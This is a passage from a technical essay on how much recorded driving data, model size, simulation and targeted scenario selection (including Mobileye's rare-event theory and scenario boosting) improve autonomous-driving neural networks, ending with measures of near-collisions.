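Naumann and colleagues suspected that their network, which had 18.4 million parameters (adjustable values), was too small to use all the data, so they repeated the experiment with a network of 31.5 million. The larger network matched the smaller one's best error with only about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one needed. For lane changes, it needed 78% less.

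Part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore due to the network being too small. A team with 3,000 hours and the smaller network could have gained as much by enlarging the network as by recording another 5,000 hours, and enlarging it would probably have cost far less. The 6.6% limit also applies only to one small network with one camera. Adding left and right cameras, which the researchers tried with 512 hours of data, improved lane changes and turns by 4–5% and made almost no difference to lane keeping.

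Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied the balance between data and model size much more thoroughly in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's test drivers. Their networks received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. From these inputs, the networks predicted how eight road users, including Waymo's car, would move over the next 11 seconds.

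The networks predicted movement much as a language model predicts text. At each step, a network assigned a probability to every small movement on a fixed list. Its error, called the loss, was higher when it had given a lower probability to the movement that happened.

The researchers trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven computation budgets. Within a budget, a larger network can represent more of what the data contains but has to train on fewer examples, so for each budget C they looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and train on about 2.8 times as many examples.

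They describe the loss with a formula that gives model size and data separate terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of examples, and E is the part of the loss that increasing either cannot remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer on a fixed computing budget can trade 1% of one for 1% of the other. At the best balance no such trade lowers the loss, so 1% more of either must reduce the loss by the same amount. A developer at this balance is short of computation and has no reason to favor more data over a bigger model. The choice matters for developers who are not at this balance, as seems to have been the case with NVIDIA's smaller network.

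In Waymo's experiments, the models' loss fell steadily as training compute grew, but the curve flattened slightly towards the end, and a formula with a minimum loss above zero fitted it better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the loss was approaching a limit set by the real unpredictability of traffic. They think the flattening more likely came from the limited amount of data, overlaps between training examples and the simple description of each scene.

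One result from Baniodeh and colleagues supports collecting more data. For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more examples for its size. They suggest that this is because most driving is alike, and a network needs many examples to learn the less common kinds. They add that choosing the training examples better might serve the same purpose. A smaller network is also easier to run on the car's own computer.

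How much a network learns from each recording also depends on what it has to predict. *DriveVLA-W0*, an October 2025 paper, describes driving models that learn to predict upcoming camera images as well as the car's path. An image contains many thousands of numbers and a path only a few, so each clip gives the model more to learn from. These models gained more from extra data than models that predicted only the path.

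### When the network drives

NVIDIA's researchers also tested their networks in a simulator, measuring how far a car drove before it left the road. This distance increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither enlarging the part of the network that plans the path nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator's helped.

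The test used only two motorway scenes with very little other traffic, where the car had hardly anything to do except stay in its lane, so we can learn almost nothing from it about junctions or pedestrians. Still, a car that can't drive more than a kilometre on a nearly empty motorway has a serious problem, and training on 32 times as much data did not help. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift. They suggest training on examples of cars returning to the middle of the lane, or training the network while it drives.

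Zheng and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in three-dimensional simulations rebuilt from 100 real scenes. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 training clips (roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours). Scores for route following and efficiency kept rising.

Waymo's networks, by contrast, kept getting better at driving. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each network a short extra round of training to follow a route, then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenes where some of the other road users could react to it. The number of failed scenes fell steadily as training computation increased. A scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision or got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had. The count combines all three kinds of failure, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came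 from fewer collisions.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. NVIDIA's network learned from real camera images but was tested on computer-generated ones, so it may have failed partly because the simulator looked unfamiliar. Waymo's simulator doesn't use images, so it avoids this problem. NVIDIA measured how far a car drove before leaving the road, which gives small errors time to build up, while Waymo's drives ended after half a minute. Waymo's policy also generated 128 possible paths at every step and favoured one close to the others, which tends to filter out unusual mistakes. Waymo also enlarged its networks along with the data.

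Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared networks of different designs, so too many things changed at once. This is a fair criticism of some of that work, but it doesn't explain the plateau that Naumann and colleagues found at NVIDIA, because they kept the design the same and varied the data. It seems more likely that extra recordings improve closed-loop driving when the network is large enough and can correct its own small errors, and help little otherwise.

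*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation learning with reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Both policies trained on nine-second scenes without traffic lights, taken from a dataset that Waymo has released to researchers. The imitation-learning policy improved with more data up to about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving, and then levelled off. The reinforcement-learning policy had at most 10,000 scenes but could practise in them repeatedly. It hit other cars and left the road much less often than the imitation-learning policy, and covered 99% of the distance to its goal.

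In this simplified world, practice helped more than extra recordings. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because that policy trained for much the same things that the test measured, while the other trained to resemble human drivers. The two networks also had different designs. Waymo saw gains with thousands of times as much data, which suggests that the plateau at 50 hours is specific to this policy and not a limit of imitation in general.

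Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the future positions of surrounding vehicles from a network's internal signals. With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But for both policies, the signal for the other vehicle usually became strong only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it. The analysis covers only crashes, so it can't show how often the networks detected a danger in time.

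Another result comes closer to measuring how much recorded data simulation can replace. In a September 2026 lecture listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, the computer-vision researcher Andreas Geiger described policies trained first on recordings and then in simulated reconstructions of dangerous scenes. The simulated training reduced collisions by 45%, which would otherwise have required 14 times as much recorded data. For a policy at that stage, simulation seems to be the limiting factor. The ratio presumably depends on how much simulated training the policy has already had, and the reconstructions were based on real recordings.

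### Which recordings

About 92% of the examples in NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of data were lane keeping, 5% were turns and 3% were lane changes. The data therefore included roughly 430 hours of turns, and the error in turns was about twice the error in lane keeping. Recording more data in the same proportions would be a slow way to reduce the error in turns.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of changing the mix of clips while keeping the total at 2 million. They sorted their recordings into 23 types of scenario and added clips of two that their model handled badly: changing lanes to leave a main road for a side road, and joining a main road from a side road. When the number of clips of joining a main road rose from 643 to 2,569, the average error in that scenario fell by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593 metres. For leaving the main road, increasing the number of clips from 4,972 to 21,836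 cut the error by a third.

The extra clips of cars joining a main road made up only a thousandth of the training set. If the overall curve from the same study applied to this scenario, the same improvement from general driving would have taken about 4.5 times as much data, or another 7 million clips. This is consistent with Guo's argument that variety matters more than mileage, and it gives Tesla a good reason to filter its recordings with triggers. Volume still matters, though, because a fleet has to drive far enough to find the examples.

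These scenarios were also not very rare. Joining a main road made up about one clip in 3,100 in the original mixture, or one in about every 23 hours of driving at 27 seconds a clip. The ladder that falls once in a million miles is a much harder case. Zheng and colleagues measured these gains in open loop too, so it is uncertain how much better the car would have driven.

A model can sometimes handle a situation without having seen it. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues left two types of scenario out of the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at high speed. A model trained on 50,000 clips did badly at this, but with 2 million clips the error fell to about the level of similar scenarios in the training data. The researchers think that the model combined what it had learned from fast driving with what it had learned from steering around obstacles slowly. If this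 works widely, a developer doesn't need to record every kind of event in the long tail. But fast driving and slow steering around obstacles were both common, and it is harder to see which common experiences would teach a car about the ladder.

Recordings also contain other people's driving, which is useful for training. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the movements of the road users around Waymo's cars, then tested them on predicting the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by a Waymo test driver. Every observation came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from a different set of cameras might help less. Still, the result suggests that a developer can get some value from cars it doesn't drive, which is encouraging for Uber's plan.

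### A small model that beat Alpamayo

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day*, published in November 2026, makes a case for training on less data. KE:SAI trained a driving model on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in under a day on one machine with eight processors. In a simulator called AlpaSim, the model did better than two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours, about 44 times as much, and reports that it has 10 billion parameters, compared with 68 million for KE:SAI's model.

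KE:SAI attributes much of its success to preventing shortcuts. In most recordings the car's speed hardly changes, so a model given the current speed can score well by proposing to keep it. On the road, such a model brakes too late when the car in front slows down. Similarly, a model given the route can steer towards the next route point even when it lies off the road.

The group therefore trained its model in three stages. The model first learned to interpret camera images, then to drive with speed as an input, and finally to follow a route. In the last stage, three-quarters of the examples still had no route points. More recordings of ordinary driving probably wouldn't have fixed these problems, because the shortcuts work in ordinary driving no matter how much of it is recorded.

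The two teams' models differ in almost everything, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Alpamayo 1 is a more general model that also explains its decisions in words, and KE:SAI's comparison doesn't include the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters according to NVIDIA. The result does show that a model can do well in AlpaSim without 80,000 hours of recordings or billions of parameters. The training method must also matter a great deal, because the winning network was about 150 times smaller and used far less data, whereas in NVIDIA's 2025 experiment a larger network seemed to be the remedy for a shortage of data.

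KE:SAI's model may have had some advantage in AlpaSim because more than nine-tenths of its training data came from a public NVIDIA collection that also supplies AlpaSim's scenes. Another seven hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. KE:SAI says that the model was trained only to imitate human drivers, with no closed-loop training. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on a rival model, describes KE:SAI's model as trained further in AlpaSim, but this may refer only to those seven hours.

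KE:SAI also runs a public AlpaSim competition with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) records that the organisers corrected the scoring in October, after it had wrongly failed cars for leaving a permitted corridor. Results can vary from one run to the next, so the organisers give the finalists extra runs, and small differences in score don't mean much.

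AlpaSim is a closed-loop test. It rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains, redraws the camera images at every step from wherever the model has taken the car. But in the competition track that *Lao Siji* used, the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, so the test leaves out the reactions that many dangerous situations depend on.

The number of scenes is an even greater limitation. *OPTED* (2026), which also tested its models in AlpaSim, used 441 public scenes. NVIDIA launched the simulator with 20-second scenes, and at that length 441 scenes would total about two and a half hours, or 74 miles at 30 mph. A situation that arises once in a million miles will almost certainly be missing unless somebody deliberately included it.

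A model with a perfect score could still fail often. If a model fails a proportion p of scenes, its chance of passing all 441 is (1 − p)^441, which is still 5% when p is about 0.7%, or one failure in every 147 scenes. At 30 mph, that is one failure every 25 miles. The competition's private set is larger, but it would need to be thousands of times larger to be much use for estimating the rate of crashes that happen once in hundreds of thousands of miles.

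Organisers can get around this by deliberately choosing dangerous scenes, but then they no longer measure a failure rate per mile. In another September lecture, Geiger presented Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of simulated routes with 30 objects and 70 scenarios that were absent from the models' training data. Several leading models did far worse when the objects and scenarios were new, including TransFuser++, which belongs to the same family as KE:SAI's model. They had memorised how to avoid certain obstacles and did not react to new ones.

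## Mobileye's argument that rare events defeat data collection

Extra recordings improved driving models slowly in most of these experiments. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) proposes an explanation. It is by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, the chief technology officer and chief executive of Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. They calculate that the amount of data a network needs grows with the square of a scene's rarity. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) had already called rare events the root of the safety problem. Mobileye's calculation also specifies how fast the data requirement grows, which makes the claim easier to check.

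### Why a rare scene is hard to learn

The calculation concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training neural networks. After each example, SGD takes one step, shifting the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces its error on that example.

Most driving scenes are common and have several correct actions. Suppose that when drivers come up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, half overtake and half stay behind. A network that gives each choice a probability of 50% has nothing left to learn about this scene. But every recording contains only one choice, so training shifts the parameters towards overtaking after one example and back after another. These shifts cancel out on average, but they never stop, and they disturb parameters the network uses for other scenes.

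A rare scene may have only one correct response. If a motorcyclist is lying in the road, the car has to avoid them, so training on every recording of this scene shifts the model's parameters the same way, but such recordings are rare.

Three quantities determine whether the network learns the rare scene. T is the number of training steps, each of which uses one example. p is the share of examples that show the rare scene. d is the number of input dimensions, which is how many numbers describe each example.

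To learn the scene, the network has to move one particular combination of parameters far enough in the right direction. The scene appears about pT times in T steps, and each appearance moves the combination by a similar amount:

signal ≈ pT

Almost all the other steps push it at random. A random push in d dimensions spreads over all of them, so only about 1/√d of it acts along the direction that matters. Random pushes also partly cancel, so T of them add up to only about √T times the size of one:

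noise ≈ √T × 1/√d = √(T/d)

The network can learn the scene reliably once the signal is at least as large as the noise. That requires pT ≥ √(T/d), which rearranges to:

T ≥ 1/(d·p²)

The formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows how quickly the data requirement grows but not how many miles a developer must record. With d = 1,000 and a scene that makes up one example in a million, T is a billion steps, in which the scene appears 1,000 times. If the scene is ten times rarer, T is 100 billion steps and the scene has to appear 10,000 times. The requirement grows a hundredfold because each appearance takes ten times as long to arrive, and more noise builds up in the meantime, so ten times as many appearances are needed to outweigh the noise.

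If the developer chooses the training examples so that the rarer scene appears ten times as often, making up one in a million instead of one in ten million, the requirement falls a hundredfold, from 100 billion steps back to a billion. Mobileye's remedy is based on this reduction.

### From one scene to the long tail

To extend the result to all rare scenes, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, a pattern in which frequency falls as a power of rank. If i is a scene's rank, with 1 the most common, its share of the examples is

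p_i = i^(−β)/Z

Here Z makes the shares add up to 1, and β, which must be greater than 1, sets how fast they fall. When β = 2, the tenth most common kind of scene is 100 times rarer than the first. When β = 1.25, it is only about 18 times rarer, so the tail is heavier, meaning that rare kinds make up much more of the total.

Now suppose the network has learned every kind of scene up to rank i and none beyond it. Its remaining error, ε, is roughly the combined share of all the rarer kinds, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The rank is therefore about ε^(−1/(β−1)), and the next scene to learn has a share of about ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this share into the earlier formula gives:

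T ≥ 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1)))

With d fixed, the error therefore cannot fall faster than T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). This rate is T^(−1/4) when β = 2 and T^(−0.1) when β = 1.25.

The network needs much more data to halve its error when β is smaller. With β = 2, it must learn twice as many kinds of scene. The rarest of them is four times rarer than before, so the network needs 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, it must learn 16 times as many kinds, and the rarest is 32 times rarer, so it needs 1,024 times as much data.

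Noise causes only part of this. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyzes a Zipf distribution in which every example has one definite answer, and its exponent, in Mobileye's notation, is (β−1)/β, exactly twice Mobileye's. With β = 1.25, halving the error would take 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. So a long tail greatly increases the data needed even when nothing is ambiguous, and ambiguity squares the factor of increase.

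### The exponents that Mobileye cites

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer their result as an explanation for the exponents researchers have measured in the "Chinchilla law" for language models. They write that these exponents are below 0.1, and that at 0.1 a hundredfold reduction in error would take 10^20 times as much data. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), calculates that a ten-thousandfold reduction would take 10^40 times as much.

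The Chinchilla paper doesn't support this. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained the language model Chinchilla for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit to 240 data points reconstructed from the original paper gave 0.35 and 0.37, which are even further from 0.1.

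Mobileye's second post gives a range of 0.05 to 0.1 for the exponents. These small values probably come from an earlier study by OpenAI and Johns Hopkins researchers, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The study reported exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation, all within Mobileye's range.

The wrong citation matters because the two studies fitted different formulas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exponents from different formulas take different values even when they play the same role. Kaplan and colleagues' curve falls towards zero, while Hoffmann and colleagues' falls towards a floor of 1.69, which represents the part of text that nobody could predict. A formula without a floor treats the unavoidable loss as if more data could remove it, which makes progress look slower.

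Mobileye's theory is about the error that more data can remove. In its model, the choice of whether to overtake always stays unpredictable, and ε measures only the scenes the network hasn't learned yet. The theory should therefore be compared with exponents from curves that have a floor. With an exponent of 0.28, reducing the removable error a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, and with 0.37 it takes roughly 300,000 times as much. NVIDIA's driving curve also has a floor, and its exponent of 0.396 gives a figure closer to 100,000. The estimate of 10^20 is therefore too high by more than twelve orders of magnitude, but the practical conclusion still holds, because no company could record even 100,000 times as much driving as Tesla already does.

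The correction also weakens the evidence for the theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, but they don't report measuring β for driving, and a Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 would need a β of about 2.3. Other theories can also produce small exponents, so slow improvement is poor evidence for Mobileye's mechanism in particular. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponents for data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps in predicting the next word. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the curves of language models they trained on two collections of text.

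### How much carries over to real networks

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used a very simple network for their proof, with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its examples are slight variations on one common scene, each labeled at random with one of two equally likely answers. The rest are rare examples with fixed labels. They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse because noise would compound from layer to layer, but they don't test this.

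Real rare scenes may take fewer examples to learn than those in Mobileye's model, because they have a lot in common. The model gives its rare examples arbitrary labels, so learning one teaches the network nothing about the others. Li Auto's model learned to steer around obstacles at high speed without any examples of it, apparently by combining fast driving with avoiding obstacles at low speed. A network that already recognises people and motorcycles should likewise need fewer examples of a motorcyclist lying in the road than one that starts from nothing. Pretraining, in which a network first learns general skills from other data, doesn't change the formula, but it may leave much less to learn from the rare scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this, and list pretrained networks among the techniques that improve the ratio of signal to noise.

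The noise may not last as long as the formula assumes, either. In Mobileye's finished network, each hidden unit that recognises a group of rare examples is off when the common scene appears. SGD doesn't change a unit while it is off, so common scenes would no longer disturb it. The derivation treats the noise as constant and doesn't show how long the units take to specialise, so it seems to me more like an estimate than a full proof.

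Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that their analysis also holds for larger batches. Many developers average the shifts from a batch of B examples before changing the parameters, which reduces the noise at each step. The required number of steps falls to 1/(d·B·p²), but each step uses B examples, so the total number of examples stays the same.

The choice of training method is harder to assess. Most large networks train with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the size of the shift separately for each parameter. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compared Adam with plain gradient descent on handwritten digits, to which about 10,000 rare classes with five examples each had been added. The rare classes made up half of the examples. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while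 Adam made progress on both halves.

Kunstner and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so random sampling can't have caused the difficulty. Plain gradient descent was slow because rare classes contribute little to the average and so produce very small shifts. This is a second reason why rare scenes are hard to learn, and Adam largely removes it. It is doubtful that Adam also removes the noise Mobileye describes, because enlarging a parameter's shifts enlarges both signal and noise. Adam's advantage over gradient descent may also depend on the data. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simplified relative of Adam and finds that it scales better than gradient descent when β is 1 or less, but worse when β is greater than 1, as Mobileye assumes.

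Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's claim of "fundamental information-theoretic limits" is clearly too strong. It would mean that the data doesn't contain enough information for any method to learn faster. But each rare example in their model has one fixed label, so a program that simply stored examples could return the correct label after storing it once. The squared data requirement comes from using SGD on an unweighted mixture of scenes. Developers can therefore address it by changing how they train, which is much easier than changing the frequency of rare events such as a motorcyclist falling over.

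### Prediction error and crash risk

All of these curves, like NVIDIA's, measure average prediction error, which barely reflects rare events and so is a poor guide to crash risk.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a similar point themselves in *Driving The Long Tail*. Suppose a system fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist. Its average loss and average time between failures may both look acceptable, but it will hit the next fallen motorcyclist too. They conclude that average loss is the wrong target for safety.

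I think this is correct, but it undercuts the figure of 10^40 earlier in the same post. That figure is the amount of data needed to cut the average loss to one in a million, "the kind of leap we need for safety-critical driving". If average loss is a poor measure of safety, a developer may not need to reduce it that far. A car could become much safer with little change in its average loss if it improved in the right scenes.

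Waymo had tested this idea in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), using more than 14,000 hours of driving cut into 10-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, Waymo's car was the only thing moving. A policy trained on a random tenth of the data did just as well as one trained on all of it.

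Bronstein and colleagues then chose the tenth differently, using a model that predicts how difficult a segment is. They trained the model on 5,600 segments that had led to a collision or near miss in simulation, and 80,000 that hadn't. Waymo already had these examples because it ran new versions of its software in simulation on recorded segments, and people had labelled some of the results. When difficult segments were favoured in training, the driving policy had 15% fewer collisions in closed-loop tests than when it was trained on all the data, and it stayed on its route more often.

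Training the policy on ten times as many ordinary recordings did not improve it, but choosing better recordings from the same set made it safer. The policy may have been too small to benefit from the extra data, since Waymo's later networks kept improving with far more hours.

### Scenario boosting

Mobileye wants to automate this choice. Its method adapts boosting, an older technique that gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong and then trains again. Taken to its limit, boosting minimises the largest loss on any single example instead of the average loss.

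Shalev-Shwartz had worked on this a decade earlier. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) describes training as a game in which one player chooses examples that are hard for the model and the other improves the model. It shows that a few rare examples are sometimes enough for good results on new examples of the same kind. It also points out the main weakness, which is that a single outlier can make the result meaningless. If somebody has labelled a shadow as a pedestrian, the model will never get that example right, and the first player will keep choosing it.

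Scenario boosting replaces single examples with named scenarios:

minimise over θ the maximum over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) from G(s)

θ stands for the network's parameters, f_θ(x) is its output for input x, y is the correct output, and ℓ is the loss. A scenario s is a description in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", G(s) is a source of many different examples of it, and E is the average over those examples. Training aims to lower the average loss on whichever scenario currently has the highest. One bad label among 200 clips has little effect on that average, so it no longer dominates training.

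Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of scenes of a common type, which makes up one in every 100 scenes, and in 90% of scenes of a rare type, which makes up one in ten million. The common type contributes about 100 times more to the average loss, so ordinary training concentrates on it, while scenario boosting starts with the rare type.

This can go too far because the objective doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs or how much harm it does. Mobileye's gallery of rare scenes includes an aeroplane on the road. Some scenarios may also have a high loss because there are several good ways to drive through them, or because no driver could avoid the crash. A developer would have to recognise these scenarios and leave them out, or the training would keep returning to problems it can't solve.

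### The partly hidden pedestrian

Mobileye has built two tools for scenario boosting. Meteor is a group of AI agents that looks for repeatable failures and finds similar clips in Mobileye's recordings. Genario generates artificial scenes when there aren't enough clips.

Meteor relies on an index of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, writes a description of about 120 words. It also scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity, and records details such as the weather and the type of junction. Engineers and agents can then search by description, by visual similarity or by score. Mobileye (2022) was already advertising text searches of 200 petabytes of recordings, using a snow-covered tractor as an example.

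*Driving The Long Tail* shows how Meteor handles a detection model that has missed a pedestrian. Meteor first proposes a cause, in this case that the model seems to rely on a head, torso and legs appearing together. It therefore gives too little weight to a visible body when a barrier or bulky clothing hides part of it, or the edge of the image cuts part of it off.

This explanation could be wrong, so Meteor searches the index for more cases, using the queries "missing body parts", "partial pedestrian body", "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". It ranks the results, chooses the most informative clips and runs the detection model on them. If the model does much worse on these clips than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds more clips like them to the training data. If not, the first miss was probably a fluke, and adding similar clips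 would be a waste.

When too few real clips exist, Genario produces photorealistic variants. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how it changes the light, the weather, the road layout and the position of obstacles, and presents the generated scenes as an extension of real recordings. For the hidden pedestrian, Genario could presumably vary what covers the person's legs and how far away the person is.

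The example shows persuasively how to find a fault, but the mathematics describes a different problem. The noise in the derivation came from scenes with several correct actions, whereas the question of whether a person is standing behind a barrier has only one correct answer. Mobileye would probably reply that this is a reason to train detection separately. If a driver passes a half-hidden pedestrian without slowing down, the recorded path contains no sign that anybody was there, and a policy that only imitates paths can't learn to detect them. A label on the pedestrian supplies the missing information. This is a good argument, and it favours the kind of system Mobileye sells, which uses end-to-end networks as components of a larger structure.

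### What supports the remedy

Mobileye doesn't seem to have published any measured improvement from Meteor or Genario. The posts and the announcement don't give the number of half-hidden pedestrians the model missed before and after the extra training, or show whether the same number of randomly chosen clips would have helped as much.

Others have published evidence for parts of the method. Waymo's 15% reduction in collisions is the best support for concentrating on difficult scenes, though Waymo ranked scenes by a score and didn't name the failures. *M4World* (2026) provides evidence for using generated clips. It describes a simulator trained on ordinary driving and then adapted with a few clips of a truck hauling trees. Training a detection model on the simulator's synthetic clips helped it find substantially more of these trucks without making it noticeably worse at ordinary detection.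 The result covers only one type of object, and detecting a truck is easier than deciding how to respond to it.

Other researchers have built similar loops. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), meant for teams without a large fleet, inserts road users into reconstructions of real streets, measures where a driving model fails, and generates more examples of those conditions. It looks for failures at stop-sign junctions and with pedestrians emerging from behind obstacles. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a driving policy on its own training scenes and collects the ones in which the policy causes a collision or leaves the road. In both, people decided beforehand which kinds of failure to look for. Meteor has the more ambitious aim of identifying kinds that nobody has listed.

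Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument. Its tools are proprietary, and the argument counts against rivals that rely on end-to-end learning and very large fleets. In investor slides from about 2024, Mobileye had already used the long tail to question whether Tesla could succeed with data alone. Less than three weeks after the posts appeared, Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business, which Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes as a competitor to Waymo and Tesla. But Mobileye also has plenty of data, so its argument isn't an excuse for a shortage. Its technology is in more than 230 million vehicles, and over 8 million of them upload data every day, though the announcement doesn't say how much of that is video.

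### Knowing which scenes matter

If Mobileye is broadly right, the scarce input may be knowledge of which scenes a particular system handles badly, rather than recordings or simulation. A developer that knows its model misses people without visible legs can search for real clips, stage the scene with actors or generate it. Without that knowledge, it could record or simulate another billion miles and get mostly scenes the model already handles well. Tesla's triggers serve the same purpose, but only for conditions its engineers have already thought of.

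Even if a developer could find every failure, there could be too many to fix. Suppose each named scenario took the same modest effort to fix, however rare it was. With β = 1.25, cutting the remaining error to a tenth would still mean fixing 10,000 times as many scenarios. That is far better than collecting the 10 billion times as much data that Mobileye's formula requires without such fixes, but no team of engineers could do it by hand. In slides for investors, Mobileye distinguishes an optimistic case, in which a few rare events account for much of the risk, from a pessimistic one, in which each event accounts for almost none. The pessimistic case is a problem for Mobileye's method too, unless each fix also improves many related scenes.

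Discovery also depends on recorded data, labels and simulation, the inputs it is supposed to outrank. Meteor starts from failures on recorded clips, so it can't begin with a scene that no car has recorded. It also needs a correct label to establish that the model failed. Bronstein and colleagues trained on only a tenth of Waymo's recordings, but they needed all 14,000 hours to choose from, and they identified the difficult segments by running other versions of the software in simulation. Meteor also excludes, by design, one-off combinations of events that it can't name or reproduce, and nobody seems to know what share of serious crashes those combinations cause.

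This also supports the suggestion on Hacker News that Uber's recordings might be worth more for evaluation than for training. A small developer could gain a lot from using them to find its software's failures, even if it added only a few hundred clips to its training set.

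## Near-collisions: recorded on the road or generated on purpose

Developers looking for scenes that their software handles badly can start with near-collisions, where only luck, or late or hard braking or steering, prevents a crash. They can learn much of what they would from a crash, without anyone getting hurt.

Both sides of the dispute can cite near-collisions as evidence. They are far more common than crashes, so a large fleet can record many of them. But they are still rare, and the careful drivers developers employ have few. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which presents a dataset of traffic accidents, points out that they are also hard and dangerous to stage. A simulator can produce thousands overnight, but it is harder to know whether these resemble real ones.

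### Three measures and their false alarms

Time to collision is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time is the time between one leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists both among the most common safety indicators. Hard braking is any deceleration above a threshold that each company or researcher chooses.

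Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) is 30 metres from a cyclist crossing the road. The time to collision is 2 seconds, which is how long they would take to collide if neither changed speed. The driver takes a second to react, which leaves 15 metres and a time to collision of 1 second, then brakes at 6 m/s², which would count as hard braking under most thresholds. The car now reaches the crossing point about 2.4 seconds from the start instead of 2. If the cyclist left that point at 2.1 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.3 seconds.

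According to a review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, the simplest form of time to collision works when one vehicle follows another, while post-encroachment time works for crossing paths and for pedestrians and cyclists. Post-encroachment time is known only once the encounter is over, so it can help developers find recordings of near-collisions but can't be used to make a car brake in time.

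All three measures produce false alarms. A driver may brake hard after noticing a red light late, or to avoid a plastic bag. Two cars approaching each other on a bend are briefly on a collision course if each is assumed to continue in a straight line. A driver who deliberately passes close behind a cyclist produces a short post-encroachment time, even though both knew what the other was doing. Hard braking also misses near-collisions in which nobody braked and luck prevented the crash.

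Tracking errors add more. If a van's estimated position jumps by half a metre between two measurements a tenth of a second apart, the van seems to speed up by 5 metres per second. Salah and colleagues warn that a system can score well on ordinary detection tests but still produce tracks too unstable for finding conflicts, for example because it confuses two road users when one passes behind the other. Smoothing the tracks helps, though too much could hide a real swerve.

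### What fleets and dashcams record

*The Harsh Truth* (2026) analyses 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events recorded in Milan over six weeks by devices from an Italian insurance group. This averages about 81,000 events a day.

Google researchers measured hard braking per mile in cars connected to the company's Android Auto system. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares these events with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. California's local roads averaged 0.03 hard-braking events per mile and 7.5 reported crashes per million miles, so hard braking was about 4,000 times as common. On the state's controlled-access highways, it was about 600 times as common.

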